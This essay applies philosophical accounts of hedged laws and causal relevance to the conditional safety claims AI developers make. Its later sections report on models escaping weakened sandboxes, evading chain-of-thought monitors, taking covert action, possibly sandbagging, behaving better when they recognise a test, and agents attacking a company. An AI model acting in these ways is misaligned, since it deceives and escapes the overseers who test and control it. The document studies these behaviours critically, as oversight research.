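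Normic laws can also apply to chance processes. About three-quarters of the atoms in a sample of caesium-137 decay within 60 years, so it is reasonable to say that such an atom normally decays within that time. Someone who accepts this claim knows which outcome to expect, even though nothing explains why the other atoms have not decayed by then.

Some philosophers of biology, including Ruth Millikan, have denied that "normally" implies "mostly". A turtle hatchling normally grows into an adult, in the sense that this is how a healthy turtle develops, but most hatchlings die long before then. Schurz replies with an argument from selection. Living things survive only while their temperature, blood chemistry and so on stay within certain limits, and they have mechanisms that correct disturbances. If these mechanisms had not worked most of the time, the organisms would have died out. He extends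 the argument to products of culture, such as cars and governments, which he thinks have also undergone selection.

The argument is convincing for body temperature, since even a hatchling that will soon be eaten has working organs. It is less convincing for an outcome that an animal needs to reach only once, because a species can survive if a few of its members succeed and have many young. Schurz's rule that normic laws imply majorities may therefore hold for how organisms steadily function but not for their life histories.

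His argument does show a difference between biology and physics. A physicist arrives at an ideal planet, which does not exist, by ignoring nearly everything about a real one. Normal birds exist, and they can fly because of their complicated muscles, feathers and nerves, so a biologist who ignored these could not explain how they fly. Hüttemann's method of removing one factor after another therefore suits planets much better than birds.

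It is not always enough for a claim to hold in most cases. If steel ball bearings outnumbered all the marbles and beads, most spherical bodies would conduct electricity, as the law that spherical bodies normally conduct electricity implies, but their shape would still have nothing to do with it. The developer's claim that its model normally refuses to give attack code could be true even if one in every ten attempts to get the code succeeded, which is far too many for a customer worried about attackers.

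### Ranking situations by how exceptional they are

Spohn uses "normal" to describe the background conditions under which a law holds. For him, Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, is true under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his description of these as "diligently manufactured springs handled with the usual care". Physicists relied on the law long before they could say exactly what those conditions were.

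He makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A person's beliefs give each world a whole-number rank. Worlds with nothing exceptional have rank 0, worlds with an exception to normal conditions have rank 1, worlds with an exception to that exception have rank 2, and so on. To evaluate "if A, then normally B", we find the lowest-ranked worlds in which A is true and check whether B is true in all of them.

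Suppose the worlds of rank 0 contain only springs that obey Hooke's law. Worlds of rank 1 contain an overstretched spring that no longer obeys it, and worlds of rank 2 contain an overstretched spring that still does because it is made of an unusual alloy. Springs then normally obey Hooke's law, because they do so in every world of rank 0. But overstretched springs normally do not, because the lowest-ranked worlds that contain one are those of rank 1, where it does not obey the law. The ranking allows for exceptions, so the two claims are consistent.

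In *Laws, Ceteris Paribus Conditions, and the Dynamics of Belief*, Spohn holds that the issue of hedges is essentially about how we deal with exceptions when we form beliefs. One may object that a claim about springs should describe springs, not anybody's beliefs. Smith raises this objection against a similar account by Craig Boutilier in *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy*. Someone who says that a glass would normally break if she dropped it is telling us something about the glass, and only indirectly about what she expects.

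In Smith's version, the facts of the world fix which situations are more normal, and the most normal are those in which the generalisations that explain what happens around us hold without exception. Suppose we planned to take the train to the cricket but stayed home because it rained, not knowing that a fault had stopped all the trains. It is false that we would have got there if the day had been dry, but it may still be true that, other things being equal, we would have, because trains normally run.

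Spohn can reply that expectations are not arbitrary. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, presents the ranks as part of a theory of how rational people hold beliefs more or less firmly and revise them. Someone who keeps finding springs that don't follow Hooke's law should stop treating them as exceptional. The ranking should therefore change with the evidence, though two rational people with different experience may still disagree about what is normal.

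Smith avoids that problem, but he offers no theory of what makes one situation more normal than another. He grants that anyone who finds hedged claims empty may find his ranking empty too. Neither ranking will persuade such a person if the only reason for calling a situation abnormal is that the predicted outcome did not occur.

### Conclusions that new information can overturn

Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. Reasoning from hedged laws is non-monotonic, because a further premise can make a reasonable conclusion unreasonable. For example, birds can normally fly, and there is a bird in the garden, so we conclude that it can fly. If we then learn that its wings are broken, we withdraw the conclusion but still believe both premises. If we had started from "all birds can fly", we would have had to give up that premise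 or deny that the animal was a bird.

Not every new fact has this effect. If birds can normally fly and normally have feathers, then feathered birds can normally fly. Suppose 5 per cent of birds cannot fly and 2 per cent have no feathers. Then at most 5 of every 98 feathered birds, or about 5.1 per cent, cannot fly. Learning something normal about a bird therefore hardly weakens the conclusion that it can fly, though an unusual fact may reverse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that we get the same logic of conditionals whether we interpret "normally" by high probability or by ranked worlds.

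This logic also removes the contradiction that Mott found in Fodor's simple proposal. The law that thirsty people normally drink does not imply that thirsty people who believe the water is poisoned normally drink, because thirsty people do not normally believe this.

Earman, Roberts and Smith complained that a hedged law gives a prediction no definite probability. A normic law gives it a rough probability, provided that nothing else we know about the case is unusual. Anyone who uses such a law must therefore consider everything relevant she knows about the case. Likewise, a customer who reads that a model normally refuses harmful requests should ask what is unusual about her own requests.

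The accounts place different demands on the statement that, ceteris paribus, As are Bs:

| Account | What the statement means | What it must satisfy to be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Shared practice (Lange) | People may infer B from A unless they recognise interference | Trained people can justify calling something interference without first checking for B, and the inference is reliable enough for their purposes |
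| Capacities (Cartwright, Hüttemann) | As have a disposition towards B, even when it is hidden | By varying the other factors, scientists can find out what an A would do without them |
| Normic laws (Schurz) | As are normally Bs | Most As are Bs |
| Ranked worlds (Spohn) | B is true in the least exceptional worlds in which A is true | An A without B is more exceptional than an A with B |

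## How safety claims about AI models are made conditional

Real companies make claims like that of the imaginary developer with the input filter. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one language model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests. The classifiers block requests for exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, and another Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So Anthropic claims only that the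 underlying model is safe enough for everyone to use with these safeguards in place.

### The parts of a safety case

Developers can set out a conditional safety claim, with their reasons for it, in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power used them before AI companies did.

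According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the conclusion of a safety case must be that the system is safe enough, not just that its design meets a standard or that the developer used the best available tests. Whoever makes the case must also state its assumptions and the conditions under which the argument is valid, so the hedge on the conclusion is supposed to be definite.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes a common notation made up of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose the imaginary developer's top claim is that its model almost never gives working attack code to customers who run it with the filter on and the internet cut off. Those two settings are the context. The argument splits the claim into two sub-claims, that the filter stops nearly all requests for attack code and that the model refuses nearly all of the rest. The evidence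 is a test with 10,000 such requests. The developer also assumes that real attackers will write requests like those in the test, and it cannot check this by rerunning the test.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, a customer has obtained attack code with the filter on.
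- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the program that graded the test recorded working code as broken.
- An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, every request in the test was in English, and the customers write in forty languages.

An interfering factor prevents an outcome, whereas a defeater may only remove a reason for expecting it. If the grading program was faulty, for example, the test results no longer support the developer's safety claim, but the model may still be as safe as the developer says. Withdrawing a conclusion because of new information is a form of non-monotonic reasoning, which Schurz and Spohn study.

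### From the top claim to the assumptions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes an argument of this kind about misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The top claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Eight numbered claims support it. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds and deals with each:

- It expects little harm from misalignment that it already knows about (Claim 2).
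- It considers severe misalignment that it has not noticed, and that pervades a model's behaviour, very unlikely (Claim 3).
- It expects little harm from severe misalignment that it has not noticed and that appears only in certain contexts (Claim 4).
- It considers the risk low that somebody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model (Claim 8).

Claims 5 and 6 are about what happens if misalignment occurs anyway. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the known and context-dependent kinds, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate it from the pervasive kind. The remaining two claims support the others by stating that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1) and that Anthropic's threat modelling, its work on how things could go wrong, is sufficient (Claim 7).

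Two of Claim 3's four sub-claims, about experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones, support the conclusion that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, about experiments with deliberately bad training and about the training the models actually received, support only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes overall that it is "very unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Two checks that each miss a dangerous model one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they always miss it for the same reason. A misaligned model that behaved well because it recognised its tests might pass more than one of Anthropic's checks.

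One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. This would be what the safety-case literature calls an undercutting defeater, because the good test results would be genuine but would not support what Anthropic infers from them. Another limitation is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would undercut the inference from earlier models. A third is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would directly rebut Claim 1.

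Claim 7 resembles one of Hempel's provisos, because Anthropic assumes that it has not overlooked any important route to catastrophe. Anthropic does not make this comparison itself. Nobody can confirm Claim 7 by checking a complete list of such routes, but a critic can challenge it by describing one that Anthropic left out.

### Four claims and what would refute them

One of the most precise claims about Mythos 5.2 concerns sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that a model is not supposed to leave. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and gave the model more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The claim has a definite condition, these scenarios in this sandbox,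 and it would be false if someone repeated the test properly and found a rate of 15 per cent. A customer who gives the model ordinary tasks on her own computer is outside that condition, so she needs a further argument before she can rely on the figure.

Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, although in early testing they blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests. The hedge is comparative, because the claim makes sense only if we hold the attackers' skill and effort constant. It is also indefinite until someone says which attacks count. The drop in blocked requests does not refute the claim, because a classifier can stop blocking harmless questions without reducing protection. A trial would refute it if equally skilled attackers, given equal time, got past the new safeguards clearly more often than the old ones.

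In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its monitors "under adversarial conditions". These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The condition is definite because OpenAI says it means tests in which it instructs the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Anyone with access to both models could refute this by running them through the same tests and finding that Astra violated more restrictions. But "overall" allows exceptions, so the claim could still be true if Astra were worse than Sol at respecting the one restriction a customer cares about but better at respecting the others.

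The least definite of the four comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At each stage of development, OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". When it moves a model to the next stage, it is in effect claiming that they are. If harm were the only sign of insufficient protection, this claim would be as empty as "used as intended". OpenAI gives it more content by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents from which they are meant to be isolated. If a model succeeds, OpenAI learns that a protection is inadequate before the weakness has harmed anyone. However, this tests only containment, and protections must do much more than contain a model to be sufficient.

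### What it means to say that a model cannot do something

Many safety cases rest on the claim that a model can't do something dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, for instance, argues that a model lacks the cyberattack skills that would make it dangerous. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, interpret claims about such skills as conditionals. On their account, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents.

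To test for a capability, we have to choose tasks and decide what counts as success. To find out whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, we might show him some of each and check his answers against what we already know about the vases. Testing him on Yuan vases would be evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two are similar enough.

One also has to decide what belongs to the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a sequence of text fragments and gives a score to each fragment that might come next. Everything else is a background condition, including the rule for choosing among the scores, any instructions inserted before the user's first message, and the filters. On this view, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model under different background conditions. With those conditions written in, the analysis becomes:

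M can do X under conditions B if and only if, were M to try to do X under B, it would reliably succeed.

"M cannot do X under B" means that M would not reliably succeed even if it tried. A test in which the model never tries is no evidence for this. If a model refuses all 100 requests for an exploit, "every serious attempt failed" is true only because there were no serious attempts. Testers measuring capability therefore have to remove refusals and filters. When Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published security flaws its models could rediscover, it used a version of Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, which found 81.3 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

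A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score supports a claim of inability only if the model wasn't sandbagging. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised the possibility of sandbagging when OpenAI's newest models did slightly worse than before on some biology tests. He said his worry came more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores.

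The other difficulty is B. A reliable success shows that a model can do X under the conditions of that test, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed under the conditions someone tried. Those conditions depend largely on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin mention evidence that just changing how the input is split into pieces sometimes improves a model's performance. Suppose a model solves 2 of 100 hacking tasks when asked plainly, and 40 when it can run its code and correct its mistakes. A developer who only asked plainly might report in good faith that the model could not do most of those 40. In November, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The strength of the finding about Sol depends on how well OpenAI's best attempt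 brought out what Sol can do.

We can't solve this by letting B be anything. A prompt could contain a finished exploit and ask the model to copy it, and almost any model would succeed. The prompt would be a completer in Fodor's sense, and "this model can produce exploits" would be about as informative as the law that all human beings speak French. But if B allows only a plain question and no tools, inability becomes too easy to establish. A useful claim of inability has to state a range in between, for instance that the model fails with any prompts and tools a skilled team can devise in a month. Earman and Roberts have a similar requirement, that a generalisation not fail under any condition people can both describe and bring about. Harding and Sharadin build on philosophers' work on human abilities, and the connections with Fodor and with Earman and Roberts are ours.

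Even a well-tested claim that a model can't do something may be about the wrong subject. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to create malware while inexperienced programmers could create it using the model. A novice may supply a step the model can't, so a regulator worried about novices would need a claim about what they can do with the model.

### The case for and against writing it all down

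Supporters of safety cases argue that explicit assumptions give other people something to check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* argues that defeaters help readers see where the doubt lies and how much of the argument it affects. The top claim can then change to reflect that doubt. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Its August report also lists changes to its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, so readers can compare the old and new versions.

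OpenAI now accepts much of this argument. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says the proposal would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, though perhaps still not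 enough.

Critics complain that safety cases invite one-sided argument. The developer usually writes the case, wants to release the model, and chooses the claims, the tests and even the defeaters, so it will tend to look for reasons to think the model is safe. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent critic. Outside tests are a better remedy. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR were among those who tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests by the same institute and by Apollo Research.

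The critics also complain that people write assumptions down and then don't examine them. At the start of 2026, a developer could have stated that it was assuming its sandboxes would contain its models and its tests would reveal the important failures. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in internal use that the company's existing tests had not captured. Stating these assumptions would have shown critics what to check, but it would not have ensured that anyone checked.

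It also matters whether the developer says beforehand what result would change its conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, thezvi agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk, but asked what kind of higher number would have reached it. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had said in advance that a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold, a score of 3 would have been evidence that the model was below it. Without such a figure, readers cannot tell whether any score would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion.

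## First dispute: does the condition make a difference to the outcome?

A developer can announce in advance which result would change its mind and still attach a condition that makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose it claims that its model refuses harmful requests when used with the blue interface. Like the claim about the dark background and the statement that spherical bodies conduct electricity, this claim passes Pietroski and Rey's test if every failure has an independent explanation.

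Earman and Roberts doubted that anyone could add the missing requirement, that A be relevant to B, without arguing in a circle. They thought we understand this kind of relevance through our notion of a law. If that notion includes hedged laws, then defining hedged laws in terms of relevance uses the idea being defined. One could leave relevance undefined instead, but they found that "very unattractive".

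The dispute is over whether we can define relevance in terms that would help people who don't yet know whether A is relevant.

### Setting the condition from outside

Woodward (2000) argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that one factor explains another only if changing the first would be a way of changing the second. He uses Wesley Salmon's example that all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. This generalization has no exceptions, so you can't reject it by looking only for exceptions. But if a man taking the pills stopped, he still wouldn't get pregnant, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant now.

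Some ways of changing a factor don't show what it causes. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Lowering the pressure would make the barometer fall and a storm follow, but it wouldn't show whether barometers cause storms. Woodward suggests letting a random number generator choose a high or low reading, then nailing the dial in place at that reading. Whether a storm occurred would not depend on the reading chosen.

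He calls a suitable change an intervention. Slightly simplified, I is an intervention on X for the purpose of testing whether X affects Y if

- I changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for the change,
- the generalisation under test implies that this change in X will change Y,
- I affects Y, if at all, only through X, and
- I is not correlated with other causes of Y, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

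In a drug trial, doctors break the last rule if they give the drug mainly to healthier patients. They break the third if they tell patients who is getting it, because hope may help some of them recover. If the drug works by killing bacteria, the doctors' choices will be correlated with the death of the bacteria, but this correlation breaks no rule because killing the bacteria is how the drug produces recovery. A storm or a change in the law can also be an intervention if it satisfies the same rules.

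Woodward and Hitchcock based an account of explanation on this idea in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (2003). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a generalisation that gives Y as a function of X as invariant if it gives the right value of Y for at least two values of X set by interventions.

The statement about spheres fails this condition. Read as a claim that shape affects conduction, it implies that a glass cube will start to conduct if someone grinds it into a ball, and a copper ball will stop conducting if someone hammers it into a bar. Neither happens, and no piece of material gives the predicted result for both shapes. The claim about the blue interface also fails if changing the colour does not change the refusals.

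A generalisation can hold in many different circumstances without being invariant. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. This would have remained true if China had had different leaders or Mars had been somewhere else in the sky, but putting a penny into the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Likewise, a developer might report that its model refused harmful requests through the blue interface in twelve countries, on weekdays and at weekends. This would show that the country and the day make little difference, but it would be no evidence that the colour makes a difference.

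### How far the relation holds

Two values are a low standard, and a relation may meet it but fail almost everywhere else. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, therefore also compare how widely relations hold. They discuss an equation for the height of a plant,

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where X₁ is the amount of water it receives, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation may be accurate for modest changes and fail if someone floods the plant. A theory of plant physiology would hold over a wider range and would explain more.

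Whether the equation holds also depends on how the plant is watered. A high-pressure hose may damage the plant, and giving it a whole season's water on the last day will not make it much taller. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing the total with the amount of water in each week. More generally, when a relation breaks down because of something it leaves out, they recommend adding that factor as a variable. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies fails on Mars, but Newton's laws work there because they include the planet's mass and radius.

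They also describe a doctored version of Galileo's law that is right for a few chosen heights and wrong for those in between. It is invariant by the two-value standard, but they compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. They propose that a relation should hold for all values close to the actual one. That works for heights, but an input filter is either on or off, so there are no nearby values to check. For a filter, it is more useful to check whether switching it on still reduces harmful answers when the language, the users or the kind of request changes.

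Lange objected that the account fails to distinguish laws from accidents. That would matter if the aim were to find laws, but Woodward argues that people can explain things without them. One of his examples is Eric Veblen's study of the *Manchester Union Leader*, a conservative newspaper in New Hampshire, and elections there from 1960 to 1972. Veblen compared the vote in Manchester, where many people read the paper, with the vote elsewhere in the state, where few did. When the paper's coverage of its candidate went from less favourable than average to more favourable, the candidate's vote rose by 22 per cent. Woodward doubts that the effect would have lasted if the paper had begun to support liberals. But if the paper could have moved votes in those years by changing its coverage, the coverage helps explain the results. Similarly, a customer choosing settings for this year's AI model can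 use a relation that won't hold for later models.

### Whether this avoids the circle

The definition of an intervention uses many causal terms, and Woodward grants that it can't explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts. He denies that it is viciously circular, because his account of what it is for X to cause Y relies only on *other* causal relations, such as the one between I and X. He also points out that people discover by experiment whether a drug works, which they couldn't do if they had to know the answer to recognise a proper experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* accordingly classes accounts of this type as non-reductionist.

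This seems enough to escape the circle that Earman and Roberts described. To find out whether an interface's colour matters, a tester has to know that a coin toss decided the colour and that the toss affected nothing else important. She doesn't need a law, hedged or not, that connects colours with refusals.

Woodward's definition does not give Earman and Roberts everything they wanted, because it takes causation in general for granted. They thought we understand relevance through laws, whereas Woodward starts from causes and treats laws as one kind of causal generalisation, if laws are causal at all. Someone who thinks that every causal relation depends on a law could reply that his definition is still circular, only less directly. That is a reasonable objection to the definition, but it is not a reason to distrust the coin toss.

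### Comparing like with like

On Schurz's comparative reading of a hedge, relevance is part of what the law means. The law "ceteris paribus, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares two situations that differ in the amount of alcohol but match in every factor that alcohol does not influence. Factors that it does influence, such as the driver's reaction time, can also differ, because holding reaction time constant would hide part of the effect.

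This account avoids circularity to about the same extent as Woodward's. It uses influence to decide which factors to hold constant, but it doesn't assume that X influences Y. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines these factors as those that X does not influence "causally (or nomologically)", and "nomologically" means by law. To avoid Earman and Roberts's charge, the definition has to be limited to causal influence.

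When researchers test a comparative claim by random assignment and find that Y changes along with X, the result strongly supports the claim only for the population from which the sample came. If Y doesn't change, the result counts heavily against the claim even in its most general form.

Suppose a tester has 2,000 harmful requests for testing the blue interface, 1,600 of them plain and 400 split over several messages. The model refuses 95 per cent of the plain requests and 50 per cent of the split ones, whatever the colour of the interface. The tester randomly assigns 1,000 requests to each colour, so each colour gets 800 plain requests and 200 split ones, ignoring chance differences.

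| Invented numbers | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue interface | 860 | 140 | 86% |
| Grey interface | 860 | 140 | 86% |

The model does refuse 86 per cent of these requests with the blue interface, and each of the 140 failures may have an independent explanation. We can tell that the colour is irrelevant only from the second row. Now suppose the tester repeats the experiment with an input filter, counting a request as refused if either the filter or the model stops it.

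| Invented numbers | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 985 | 15 | 98.5% |
| Filter off | 860 | 140 | 86% |

The filter prevents 125 harmful answers in every 1,000 requests, so a customer has a reason to switch it on.

The first comparison would have misled the tester if users had chosen their own colours. Suppose the blue interface is the default, and people who try to trick the model tend to change it to grey. Of the same 2,000 requests, 900 plain and 100 split ones arrive through the blue interface, and 700 plain and 300 split ones through the grey. The model then refuses 905 of the 1,000 blue requests and 815 of the 1,000 grey ones. This nine-point gap comes entirely from who uses which colour, so the colour, like the barometer, is correlated with the outcome without affecting it.

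Random assignment does not remove every source of error. In a real test with 1,000 requests in each group, chance would often put the two rows of the first table one or two percentage points apart, so the test could rule out a large effect of colour but not a tiny one. The change being tested may also bring with it something else that affects the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trial in which a new teaching method beats the old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Similarly, a developer that introduced the blue interface in the same update as stricter safety training could mistake an effect of the training for an effect of the colour.

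Most comparative claims also need an exclusive hedge, because causes usually interact. Schurz proved that a comparative law holds in all circumstances only if the causes of the outcome do not interact, in a technical sense he defined. For example, a filter might catch nearly every harmful request in English but hardly any in Welsh. The 12.5-point difference in the second table therefore holds for that table's mixture of requests, and a customer with a different mixture might get less protection.

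### The mechanism behind the hedge

Strevens looks for relevance in the process that leads from the condition to the outcome. Scientists who say that, ceteris paribus, ravens are black have a particular mechanism in mind, the one that naturally colours ravens, even if they know almost nothing about how it works. On his account, "ceteris paribus, Fs are G" means that

when conditions O hold, being F brings about G by way of the mechanism M.

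M is the mechanism the speakers intend. O contains whatever M needs to run and the absence of anything that would interfere with M or undo its effect.

The speakers must mean a particular mechanism, because if any mechanism would do, almost every hedged claim would be true. With enough ingenuity, one can connect nearly anything to anything. Strevens imagines a weasel that sees the pressure of a gas rise and hits a switch to reduce the volume. Boyle's law is about what gases do by themselves, so the weasel is irrelevant to whether the law is true. The same restriction seems to exclude Woodward's electric fields, which made it true, in Fodor's sense, that charged particles accelerate at any rate we like.

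The hedge can exclude things that nobody has heard of. In another of Strevens's examples, biologists find some grey ravens and conclude that ravens vary in colour. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had stopped the birds' feathers from turning fully black. Strevens thinks they would then decide that those ravens had never been counterexamples to the claim that ravens are black. If so, that claim already excluded the pollutant, although the people who made it could not have said so.

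Strevens accepts that scientists often don't grasp the whole content of their own hypotheses. This is hard to reconcile with a principle Woodward used against Fodor's completers, that an explanation gives people understanding and so can't depend on information they don't have. Strevens could answer that he is describing what a hypothesis means, not how much of it anyone understands. But a customer has to act on what she understands, and if neither she nor the developer can tell whether O holds, the claim is of little use to her.

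A hedge of this kind does not make a claim trivial, because the intended mechanism might have produced something else. After the Second World War, many economists believed A. W. Phillips's hypothesis that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. One mechanism does produce the pattern Phillips described, but only while people's expectations of inflation stay constant. Strevens argues that this mechanism can't save the hypothesis, because the hypothesis was about the mechanisms that actually drove Western economies, where expectations changed easily.

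There is no mechanism by which roundness makes a body conduct electricity, so the statement about spheres has no target. Strevens would call such a statement defective rather than false. He says the same of the claim that hysteria causes insomnia, because Victorian doctors used "hysteria" for symptoms that had many unrelated causes. If the colour of an interface plays no part in producing a model's refusals, the developer's claim has the same defect.

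How well this answers Earman and Roberts depends on how we tell mechanisms apart. For Strevens, two stars vary in brightness by the same mechanism if the same factors explain the variation in both. He relies on a theory of explanation to determine which factors those are, and he names Woodward's among several that would work. His account then avoids the circularity to the extent that Woodward's does. If we instead use a theory that requires explanations to include laws, we would have to ask again whether those laws are hedged.

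His account has an advantage over comparing refusal rates alone, because it draws attention to what causes the refusals. Researchers once treated diabetes as a single disease, but in type 1 the body cannot make insulin, and in type 2 it makes insulin that its cells can't use properly. A hedged claim about diabetes therefore had no single set of operating conditions. A model's refusals may also have more than one cause. Some may come from a filter, which someone can turn off, and others from training, which may fail in an unusually long conversation. A developer that says "normally, the model refuses" should say which it means, so that a customer can work out which changes to her own set-up might matter.

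### Whether it matters that a model recognises a test

Developers want a safeguard to make a difference to how a model behaves, but they don't want a test to, since a test result is useful only if the model would have behaved the same way outside the test. Developers therefore hope that evaluation awareness makes no difference, and some researchers have tried to find out whether it does by changing that awareness.

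In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting. Covert action includes secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

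The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. A correlation between these mentions and better behavior would not have shown that awareness caused the behavior, because an obviously artificial scenario might both give the test away and offer little temptation, just as low pressure causes both the falling barometer and the storm. So the researchers altered the reasoning. Covert action became less frequent when the reasoning expressed awareness of a test, and more frequent when it did not. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out awareness as a partial cause of the improvement.

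This is good evidence that the condition matters, but altering a model's train of thought may not be a perfect intervention in Woodward's terms, because the change may affect the outcome other than through the model's awareness of being tested. For example, words about a test may also remind the model of its rules, which might improve its behaviour even if it did not believe it was being tested.

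Hua and colleagues tried to change awareness more directly in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025). They first trained a model to behave differently in tests in a harmless way, by adding certain optional labels to its code more often when a cue indicated that it was being evaluated. When they then adjusted the model's internal activity as it worked, it behaved as it would in ordinary use, even though the cue was still there.

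Because the researchers had built the habit in, they knew the right answer and could check their method against it. They had also worked out the adjustment from the model as it was before the special training, so they did not need an example of the habit to suppress it. The method might work less well on a model that picked up evaluation awareness by itself, since that model might represent it differently. Even so, a tester could use the method to report two rates of bad behaviour, one with awareness and one with awareness suppressed. If the two rates were close, her results would be a better guide to ordinary use.

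### One setting or two

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran another comparison of this kind, testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. It used two different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

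The model and the day were the same, so the 37-point gap comes from the difference in harness, not from progress. The first result therefore needs the words "with the standard harness". Without them, a reader might conclude that Astra can't solve puzzles that it solves easily with different software. The comparison does not show which feature of the second harness made the difference. Finding out would require adding the features one at a time.

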